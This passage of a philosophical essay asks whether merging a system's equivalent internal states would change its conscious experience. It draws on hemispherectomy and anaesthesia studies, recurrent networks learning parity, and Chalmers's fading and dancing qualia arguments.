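The first two systems can each lose any one part without losing information. In the second, the parts do different jobs, but we can recover the first bit from the other two if it is lost. The second system has as much degeneracy as the three copies and half as much redundancy.

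According to *Degeneracy*, a 2010 review, Tononi and colleagues found that increasing degeneracy in neural network models always came with a large increase in complexity, their measure of how much a system's parts are both specialized and integrated. Complexity was low when the neurons fired independently and when their firing was strongly correlated. So a system with overlapping but different parts scores much higher on complexity than one full of exact copies.

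Neither measure shows which states minimization would merge. Three copies of one bit have 2 bits of redundancy, but they only reach the states 000 and 111, which give different outputs, so no reachable states are equivalent. In the four-state parity machine, if all four states are equally likely, the switch for 1s gives 1 bit of information about the output, the switch for 0s gives none, and both together give 1 bit. Its redundancy is therefore zero, although minimization would remove two of its four states. A neuroscientist who finds high redundancy in a brain has found spare parts, but not necessarily equivalent states.

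### Half of a mouse's plan

*Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) reports what happens when part of a mouse's brain is briefly silenced. The mice had to wait a moment before licking left or right, depending on where they had felt a pole with their whiskers. During the wait, a pattern of activity in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, predicts which way the mouse will lick. Li and colleagues genetically altered the mice's neurons to respond to light, then used light to silence this area on one side of the brain.

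When the researchers stopped silencing one side, the pattern that drives the coming movement quickly returned. It didn't return after they silenced both sides, so the other side must have restored it. But each side could also hold a plan alone, even after they cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres.

This resembles the memory device with three cells and a vote, but two copies are enough here because the silenced side has no plan at all and the other side can supply one.

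The recovery was also selective, favouring the activity that drives the movement, so other differences between a disturbed brain and an undisturbed one could have remained. If such a difference never affected anything the mouse did, the two states would be equivalent under an interface that includes only the mouse's movements, and the difference would be a biological counterpart of the switch for 0s. This is the closest the results come to a merger, but they don't establish that any such difference existed. The experiment followed one simple decision for a short time, whereas equivalence concerns every possible future. The mouse also can't report whether it noticed anything, and a plan to lick may not have been conscious.

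### One hemisphere instead of two

Human patients can describe what they feel, and some have lost far more tissue than the mice did. *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (Blackmon, 2016) describes three operations, used mostly on patients with severe seizures that begin in one damaged hemisphere. In an anatomical hemispherectomy, which dates from the 1920s, surgeons remove the whole hemisphere. In a functional hemispherectomy, they remove part of it and disconnect the rest. In a hemispherotomy, they cut its connections and leave it in the skull.

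Nobody seriously doubts that people who have lost most of one brain hemisphere are still conscious. In *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021) studied how four such adults, three missing most of the right hemisphere and one missing most of the left, understood emotions and other people. Participants had to do much more than stay awake to take part.

Removing a hemisphere changes many of a person's responses, so hemispherectomy isn't minimization. Blackmon quotes Nagel's description of a person left with only a right hemisphere, who would have a smaller field of vision and partial paralysis on the right side. We could distinguish this person's brain from the original by asking her to wiggle the fingers of her right hand.

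The remaining hemisphere may also change. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, scanned a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after surgeons had disconnected one of his hemispheres following a massive stroke. They measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together, and compared him with 20 healthy people. In his preserved hemisphere, all seven of the networks they examined had stronger links with other networks than in the healthy group. He is only one patient, and comparing him with other people can't show what his own networks were like before the stroke, but the result suggests that his remaining hemisphere had changed.

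The illness also complicates the comparison, because the hemisphere that surgeons remove has usually been causing seizures, sometimes for years, and some of its functions may already have moved to the other side. If a patient says life feels better after the operation, the cause might be the end of the seizures, the loss of the tissue or the recovery that followed.

### Was the surviving hemisphere conscious before?

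Blackmon uses these operations to argue that an ordinary brain already contains many conscious minds. He assumes that a thing's experience depends only on its own internal physical properties, so that two things with the same internal properties (in the same world) can't differ in what they feel. This rules out, for example, the view that a feeling partly depends on objects outside the head. His argument has four steps:

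1. In some cases, there is something it is like to have a hemisphere detached.
2. This experience consists of an experience of interacting with the hemisphere, followed by an experience of no longer interacting with it.
3. The experience of interacting depends on the internal properties of the part of the brain that will survive, because a part that includes the other hemisphere can't be what loses contact with it.
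4. So the surviving hemisphere, or some part of it, had experience before the operation.

Surgeons could have removed either hemisphere, so the argument applies to both. Blackmon concludes that a typical person has at least three minds: one for the left hemisphere, one for the right and one for the whole brain. He applies the same reasoning to single neurons. We lose neurons all the time and stay conscious, so the brain without neuron 1 has a mind, the brain without neuron 2 has another, and the total runs to many billions. Nagel had thought that allowing two minds per brain would make the number arbitrary. Blackmon replies that we don't yet know how much brain is enough for a mind, which was true before his argument.

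He also draws support from the Wada test. Before some brain operations, doctors put one hemisphere to sleep by injecting a barbiturate into the artery that supplies it, then test the patient's language and memory while the other is awake. When the first hemisphere wakes, they repeat the test on the other. The drug usually reaches only two of a hemisphere's three main arteries, so part of the hemisphere may stay awake, but patients can talk about the experience afterwards.

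The second step is the weakest. Suppose a person has only one mind, which depends on the whole brain before the operation and on half of it afterwards. She could remember abilities she no longer has and feel their loss, even though no separate mind in the surviving hemisphere had ever felt itself interacting with the other hemisphere. Blackmon insists that detachment means losing contact with something else, not losing a part of oneself. But that is true only if the surviving hemisphere was already a subject in its own right, which is what he is trying to show.

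His assumption about internal properties gives him a better argument than the four steps do. During a Wada test, the left hemisphere is conscious while the right is asleep. The left hemisphere's internal state just after the drug takes effect can't be very different from its state just before. If experience depends only on internal state, it would be odd for the left hemisphere to have no experience just before and a rich one just after. Someone who denies that it was already conscious has to say that losing signals from the right created a new mind.

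Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) would reject Blackmon's assumption, because their theory implies that the same hemisphere in the same state could be conscious or not depending on what it is connected to. Under IIT's rule against overlapping complexes, a hemisphere has no experience of its own while it belongs to a larger complex with a higher φs, but it can gain one when the larger complex breaks up. Blackmon objects that, on such views, distinct persons would have to come and go during a Wada test. IIT's supporters could reply that one person's experience shrinks and then grows again.

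Blackmon also considers the objection that the mind depends on the brain stem, which both hemispheres share and which survives all these operations. He answers that, if so, planning and self-control in the cortex would be entirely unconscious, and that one could apply the same argument to parts of the brain stem.

If Blackmon is right, removing the right hemisphere ends both the right-hemisphere mind and the whole-brain mind, and the left-hemisphere mind wakes up and says it is still here. Its report would be true, but we could learn nothing from it about the minds that ended. We would not have heard from those minds before the operation either. Blackmon points out that whatever one hemisphere might say about interacting with the other can be "washed out" by the rest of the brain's activity before it reaches speech. Bostrom argued that the amount of experience can fall without anyone noticing,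 but his argument concerned identical experiences, and here each lost mind would have had a different experience.

### The hemisphere left in the skull

After a hemispherotomy, the disconnected hemisphere still has a blood supply. Blackmon worries that it might be a conscious being permanently unable to sense the world or act on it. If only speech and movement count as outputs, the hemisphere's minimal machine has one state, and so does the minimal machine of a patient who can never move.

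*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization* examined two children after right hemispherotomies. Average blood flow in the disconnected hemisphere was about 37% of the healthy average in one child and 76% in the other. Activity there was still organized into recognizable networks, including those for vision, hearing and movement and the default mode network, which is active when people rest or think about themselves. Using a classifier, a program that learns to sort brain scans into categories, the researchers estimated a lower level of consciousness in the isolated hemisphere.

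These findings show that a disconnected hemisphere does not always fall silent soon enough to settle whether it is conscious. They are much weaker evidence about its experience, because a classifier can only learn from brains in which researchers already have some independent sign of consciousness, and nobody has such a sign for an isolated hemisphere. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Scientific American that there is "very little, if anything, known" about what happens in one. The magazine describes possibilities ranging from random activity to an intact, conscious hemisphere, which the epilepsy researcher Tobias Bauer calls the more philosophically problematic case.

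### Shared information under anaesthesia

Brain scans of people losing consciousness might show whether redundancy itself matters. In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) use our two eyes to distinguish three kinds of information. What we can still see with either eye closed is redundant, because both eyes carry it. What we can see only with a particular eye is unique to that eye. Depth is synergistic, because stereoscopic vision needs both eyes together. Closing one eye therefore changes what we see, even though the other eye is enough for most purposes.

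Luppi and colleagues apply this to brain regions by asking how well the past activity of a pair of regions predicts their future activity. An older measure, based on an early version of IIT, takes the information that the pair's past gives about its future and subtracts the information that each region gives about its own future. Two regions carrying the same signal can then get a negative score, because the shared information comes off twice. Luppi and colleagues correct this by adding the redundancy back:

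Φ_R = Φ + redundancy.

The researchers define redundancy between two regions as the smallest of four quantities, which are the amounts of information each region's past gives about its own future and about the other's. We can try the formula on pairs of switches that each hold one bit, although the researchers apply it to continuous signals.

| Pair of switches | Φ | Redundancy | Φ_R |
|---|---|---|---|
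| Both always hold the same bit | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each keeps its own independent bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They start with independent bits and swap them at every step | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The redundancy in the first row is 1 bit, the same value that Tononi and colleagues' formula gave for two identical channels. A perfect duplicate adds nothing to the corrected measure, so merging two matching switches into one would not lower it.

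The researchers analysed scans of 15 healthy volunteers (the methods section says 16) before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol, along with scans of 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness. They divided each brain into 454 regions and calculated Φ_R for every pair. Both groups showed lower Φ_R in certain connections when consciousness was lost, mostly between regions of the default mode network, and in the volunteers it recovered when they woke up. Φ_R rose in other connections, but these increases were less robust to changes in the analysis.

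With the older measure, the same scans showed increases common to anaesthesia and brain injury, but no common decreases. Luppi and colleagues take this as evidence that the corrected measure is better. That inference assumes that integration should fall when consciousness is lost, as IIT predicts. Someone who doubted the prediction could consider both measures defensible, even though they give different results for the same brains.

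The results don't show that losing redundancy causes a loss of consciousness, because the measure that fell, Φ_R, has redundancy separated out. Redundancy also has a use in Luppi and colleagues' model, where a workspace gathers information from specialized parts of the brain, combines it and then broadcasts it. The broadcasting regions share the same information with many others. On theories that tie consciousness to a global workspace, these copies make a thought available to speech, memory and planning at once. Merging the copies into a single record might not matter if every process could still read it. But a brain that lost the copies and had no such record would lose that availability too.

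The study is limited as evidence about merging because it measures pairs of regions, not the whole brain. The researchers claim only that Φ_R tracks the loss of consciousness, not that it causes it. Some of the volunteers may have been dreaming, since other studies have found dreams in up to 27% of cases under anaesthesia. The researchers also excluded some of the 71 patients they recruited, including those with damage to more than a third of one hemisphere, so the results are weak evidence about people living with half a brain. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, published in January 2026, applies the same division of information to anaesthesia across mammalian species. This can show whether the pattern is general, but animals can't confirm afterwards that they felt nothing.

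### What a patient's report is worth

Suppose a woman says, a year after a hemispherectomy, that being herself feels just as it did before. Her report is some evidence that her experience is unchanged, because she could have described the world as flatter or dimmer, and some patients do describe losses. The evidence is imperfect because she has to compare her present experience with a memory that the surviving hemisphere now stores by itself. Someone who had the operation as a small child may have no memory to compare.

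The woman's answer is informative because the operation could have changed it. A minimized machine could never give us this kind of evidence, because it would answer as the original did no matter how merging its states had affected its experience.

This limits what we can learn from patients about merging. The operations show that someone can be conscious after losing a large amount of brain tissue, and hence that no particular hemisphere is necessary for consciousness. They don't show that a patient's experience stays the same in character or amount, and patients' reports about their vision and movement suggest that its character often changes.

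The everyday death of neurons may be closer to merging redundant states, because no ordinary test can distinguish a person before and after she loses a few cells. Blackmon remarks that for many of us, having lost a few neurons may seem no different from having kept them. But the loss could still make a difference too small to notice. Before it, the person might have answered some question differently when exhausted or feverish.

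## A neural network that merges its own states

Researchers can record the complete state of a small artificial neural network and work out which of its states are equivalent, which nobody can do for a patient's brain. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained such a network to track parity. Many of its internal states merged during training, although nobody had programmed it to do this. Their paper is about how networks learn and makes no claim about consciousness.

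### Learning parity from short sequences

The network receives 0s and 1s one at a time. It should output 0 if the number of 1s so far is even and 1 if it is odd. A two-state automaton that switches state at every 1 does this perfectly.

The network is recurrent, so its activity at each step depends on the new symbol and its activity at the previous step. It has 100 units, whose activity levels together form its hidden state. An output layer converts the hidden state into an answer. Training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights (the strengths of the connections) in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples.

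van Rossem and Saxe trained the network on every sequence of up to ten symbols, 2,046 in all, and went through the whole set 1,000 times. By the end, the network also gave correct answers for much longer sequences, which they tested up to a length of 10,000. The training did not reward this directly, since a network that had memorized the 2,046 answers would have had no training error either.

### From a tree to a finite automaton

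To see what had changed inside the network, they extracted an automaton from it after every pass through the training set. They fed in each sequence and recorded the hidden state it led to, then the state that each further symbol led to from there. They treated two hidden states as one if the distance between them was less than 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation.

At first the weights were small and random, and the automaton had only a few states, with random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every sequence. The ten-input parity table has the same structure, but here gradient descent produced it instead of a team of programmers. When the training error reached zero, states started to merge, so that different sequences led to the same hidden state. Eventually every transition led back to an existing state, and the error on longer sequences suddenly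 fell at all lengths at once.

If a network always stays within a finite set of states, the transitions between those states determine its answer to a sequence of any length. But the merged states were very close together but not identical, so small differences could have built up over time. The test with 10,000 symbols is good evidence that they didn't.

All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every possible future answer. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the merging wasn't just a side effect of all of them moving closer together.

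### Why the states merge

Suppose two sequences require the same answers from now on, and the network already gets one of them right. Nearby hidden states produce similar outputs, so moving the other sequence's hidden state towards the first one's also moves its output towards the right answer. Bringing the two states together may be the fastest way to reduce the error.

van Rossem and Saxe turn this into a simple model of two hidden states that start close together. According to the model, the squared distance between them at the end of training is

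*D* = *H*/2 + √(*H*²/4 + *L*²).

*L* measures how much the correct answers for the two sequences differ over all the continuations in the training data. *H* is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the amount of data and with how much the outputs initially differ for a given distance. If *L* is above zero, *D* is too, and the states stay apart. If *L* is zero, *D* equals *H* when *H* is positive and zero when *H* is negative. The states therefore merge only if their correct answers always agree and *H* is negative.

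Small initial weights help, because they shrink the differences between hidden states at every step, so long sequences start out with very similar ones. In the simplest case, the condition for a merger is roughly

*C* < *N* / *G*ᵐ,

where *N* is the amount of data, *m* is the length of the shorter sequence, *G* (less than 1) is the factor by which each step shrinks differences, and *C* depends on the network. If *G* is one half, each extra symbol doubles the right-hand side.

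The experiments matched this prediction. Mergers occurred only between sequences above a certain length. As the initial weights and the size of the training set varied, accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from chance to perfect at a sharp boundary. Networks on the low-accuracy side learned the training set as a tree and performed at chance on other sequences. The model covers only pairs of nearby states and leaves out noise, so it may miss other causes of merging.

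### What training leaves unmerged

After training, the automaton still had far more than two states, and the researchers had to run Hopcroft's algorithm to reduce it to the minimal two-state machine. Short sequences don't meet the condition for merging, and the hidden states of some longer ones may never have come close enough together. The training set contains about a million pairs of sequences with the same parity, so if the 103,460 mergers come from a single run on it, only about a tenth of those pairs merged.

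van Rossem and Saxe suggest that this could explain why brains seem to have redundant states. Learning may simply leave them behind, whether or not they are useful, and different animals may learn different but equivalent versions of the same algorithm.

The mergers during training also weren't minimization in the strict sense. Two states about to merge had the same correct answers, but the network still handled long sequences badly, so its actual answers to a long continuation could have differed between them. The mergers preserved the network's behaviour on the training sequences but changed it on longer ones. By contrast, the redundant states left at the end were equivalent in the extracted automaton, so merging them on paper changed no output.

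The network also had 100 units throughout, even though two histories that used to produce different patterns of activity now produced the same one. Supporters of integrated information theory would have to calculate Φ from the units and their weights, because the extracted automaton does not include them.

The researchers found similar results for tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states, and for networks with a different type of unit. The results were less clear in a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction with remainders, the attention patterns (which determine how much each symbol influences the others) merged, but the hidden states didn't.

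### Networks that do the same task differently

Other research has found large internal differences between networks that do the same task. In 2021, *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* compared this to multiple realizability, the philosophical idea that one mental state can have many physical bases.

In the simplest case, a chain of two connections with weights 2 and 3 multiplies its input by 6, and so does a chain with weights 1 and 6. We can gradually change the first pair of weights into the second without changing the output, although the activity between the two connections falls by half. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this freedom in larger two-layer networks. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activity for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network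 still sorted the items correctly. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its inputs didn't restrict the hidden activity, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its weights did.

Networks can also differ in how they remember. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied networks that must reproduce a number after a delay. One solution holds the number in a single steady pattern of activity, which needs only small weights but a lot of activity. Another passes it along a chain of patterns that reaches the output at the right moment, which needs little activity but large weights and is more sensitive to noise. Both give the same answer at the end of the delay, but their outputs can differ before then, so whether they are equivalent depends on when we read the output.

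How much networks differ depends on the task and the training. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, using 50 random starting points for each setting. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar but their weights more different, while larger networks were more alike in both. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures for one task and compared them to biological degeneracy. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes how to force such differences by penalizing each new network for resembling earlier ones.

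Most of these networks, however, are not behaviourally equivalent. Equivalence requires the same response to every possible input, which is a much stronger condition than doing the same task equally well. When Huang and colleagues tested their networks on trials or delays twice as long as in training, networks with similar training errors performed differently.

### Merging one state at a time

These studies show that states can merge a few at a time. They are not about experience, and there is no particular reason to think that a parity network has any. But if merging the redundant states of a conscious system changed its experience, we could ask when during the merging the change would happen.

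The five-state parity machine shows what the steps look like. We can reduce it by redirecting one transition at a time, as Malicki does for Turing machines:

1. On input 0, a leads to b. Redirect this transition so that a leads to itself.
2. On input 1, d leads to b. Redirect it to a. Nothing leads to b any more, so we can delete b, which leaves four states.
3. On input 0, c leads to d. Redirect it so that c leads to itself. Nothing leads to d any more, so we can delete d, which leaves three states.

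The table follows the three machines through the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, starting from e.

| Machine | After 1 | After 0 | After 1 | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five states | a | b | d | c | a |
| Four states | a | a | c | d | a |
| Three states | a | a | c | c | a |
| Output of all three | even | even | odd | odd | even |

The outputs match for every other sequence too, because each redirection only swaps a destination for an equivalent one.

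The internal record of 0s does change. The five-state machine keeps this record from the first 1 onward. The four-state machine counts only the 0s since the latest 1, and only while its output is "odd". The last redirection removes the record completely.

We can imagine merging redundant states in the same way in a much larger machine that is conscious and organized like a human brain. If the minimal machine at the end had no experience, then experience must have disappeared at some point or faded gradually along the way.

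### Fading qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) considers a similar series of small steps, in which chips replace neurons. Chalmers uses this series to defend his principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organization, in roughly the sense that a CSA captures, have the same experiences.

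Suppose that a silicon robot with exactly your organization had no experience. We could replace your neurons one by one with chips that do the same job until you became a copy of the robot. If experience vanished at a single replacement, swapping one neuron would switch a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law has such a jump. If experience faded instead, someone halfway along, whom he calls Joe, might see only tepid pink at a basketball game where you see bright red uniforms. Joe would still say and believe that they were bright red. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that experience doesn't fade. He presents this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof.

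The argument is weaker when the steps are mergers. A merger changes the system's organization, unlike replacing a neuron with a chip that copies it, so a sudden loss of experience is easier to accept. In the parity machine, the last redirection abruptly removes the record of 0s, and a theory that tied some experience to that record could explain why the experience stopped at that step.

It is also less clear that Joe would be mistaken. Chalmers takes beliefs to depend on how a system functions, so he can say that Joe, whose functioning is intact, still believes the uniforms are bright. The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might realize he was going blind but be unable to say so. Chalmers answers that a new belief would need a change in processing, even one that didn't affect behaviour, and that Joe's processing hasn't changed. Mergers do change the processing.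 They may be unlikely to create a new belief, but they could weaken the belief that the uniforms are bright along with the experience, until Joe says they are bright without believing it. Chalmers accepts that experience fades when we fall asleep, because our functioning fades with it.

If a merger removes only the difference between two experiences, the merged machine may not be mistaken about its experience. Suppose being in state a felt slightly different from being in state b. The machine could never have reported the difference, because both states lead to the same outputs. Joe's claims are false because he says he can see distinctions that have gone from his experience, but the merged machine would make no such claim.

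A defender could rely on behaviour alone and say that anyone who describes bright red uniforms and answers every possible question about them sensibly is seeing bright red. The argument would then work for mergers, but it would work equally well for McDermott's gradual conversion of a program into a lookup table.

### Dancing qualia

The fading argument doesn't rule out that your silicon counterpart has different experiences, such as seeing blue where you see red. To argue against this, Chalmers imagines replacing your brain a tenth at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must change your experience enough that you'd expect to notice. We install the chips for that tenth as a backup circuit next to your own neurons, with a switch that selects which of the two is connected to the rest of your brain. Flipping the switch back and forth would make your experience alternate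 between two colours. But your organization would stay the same, so you wouldn't notice any change, even if you were paying full attention. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistake.

We can adapt this argument to mergers confined to a small part of the brain. Suppose the backup circuit is a version of your colour-processing area with its redundant states merged, and we count every signal to the rest of the brain as an output. Flipping the switch changes none of these signals, so if your experience changed, nothing outside the colour area could register it. Chalmers accepts something like this for single neurons, since he requires a replacement chip to reproduce only the neuron's local function, not the arrangement of its molecules.

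But this doesn't justify minimizing a whole brain, where speech and movement are the only outputs, because no unchanged part would remain to notice a difference. Chalmers says that the replaced part can't be too large. If half the brain were replaced, we could reasonably say that flipping the switch creates a new person, whom we wouldn't expect to notice a change. He suggests a limit of perhaps 20% or 25%.

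Even the local version implies that a lookup table could replace the colour area without changing experience, which many people would not accept. The table could send the same signals at the same moments, so the rest of the brain couldn't notice that change either. Someone who denies that a table can contribute to experience in the way neurons do must say that the organization inside the colour area matters, even when it makes no difference outside. The argument then no longer shows that merging states inside that area preserves experience.

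### How much organization has to survive?

A functionalist might reply that merging does preserve organization, at a coarser grain. Chalmers's wording seems to allow this, because he counts a grain as fine enough if it determines the system's "behavioral capacities and dispositions". The three-state description of the parity machine determines these, and the five-state device also fits that description. Read literally, his principle implies that the two devices have the same experience, if they have any.

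However, the same reading applies to lookup tables, and Chalmers allows that these might have no mind. He therefore presumably needs a finer grain than his definition requires. He says that the level of neurons is probably sufficient and that a coarser one might be. If neurons are the right level, we can merge states inside neurons but not states that differ in which neurons are firing. We can't tell from his argument whether a coarser level would be enough.

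Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects a different premise. He finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection would miss a real change in experience if exactly the same information reaches the front of the brain after the switch. On this view, merging could change what someone feels without giving them any way to find out. A commenter on his post sided with Chalmers, who claimed only that unnoticed changes were implausible, not that they were contradictory.

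Chalmers also argues against this reply. The molecules in our brains change constantly while our neurons keep doing the same jobs. If experience could change drastically without our noticing, we would have no good reason to rule out that our own is changing all the time. Redundant states would raise the same worry without any surgery. A conscious machine with an idle switch for 0s might feel different every time the switch flipped, even though no other part of it would respond.

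But Chalmers's principle doesn't exclude this possibility, because it requires two systems to have the same experience only when they are in corresponding states. The states a and b do not correspond at the fine grain, so the principle allows them to differ in experience. One can agree with Chalmers that replacing neurons with perfect chips leaves experience unchanged and still think flipping the idle switch changes what the system feels.

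Kanai and Ma's original proposal avoids the problem by denying that equivalent states ever differ in experience. No experience would then fade or dance as the states merge, whatever the order and however large the part. This view is consistent, but merging the states gradually doesn't independently support it, since someone who thinks that a and b feel different can describe every step just as accurately. The proposal also implies that real enjoyment would feel the same as a perfect, permanent pretence of it.
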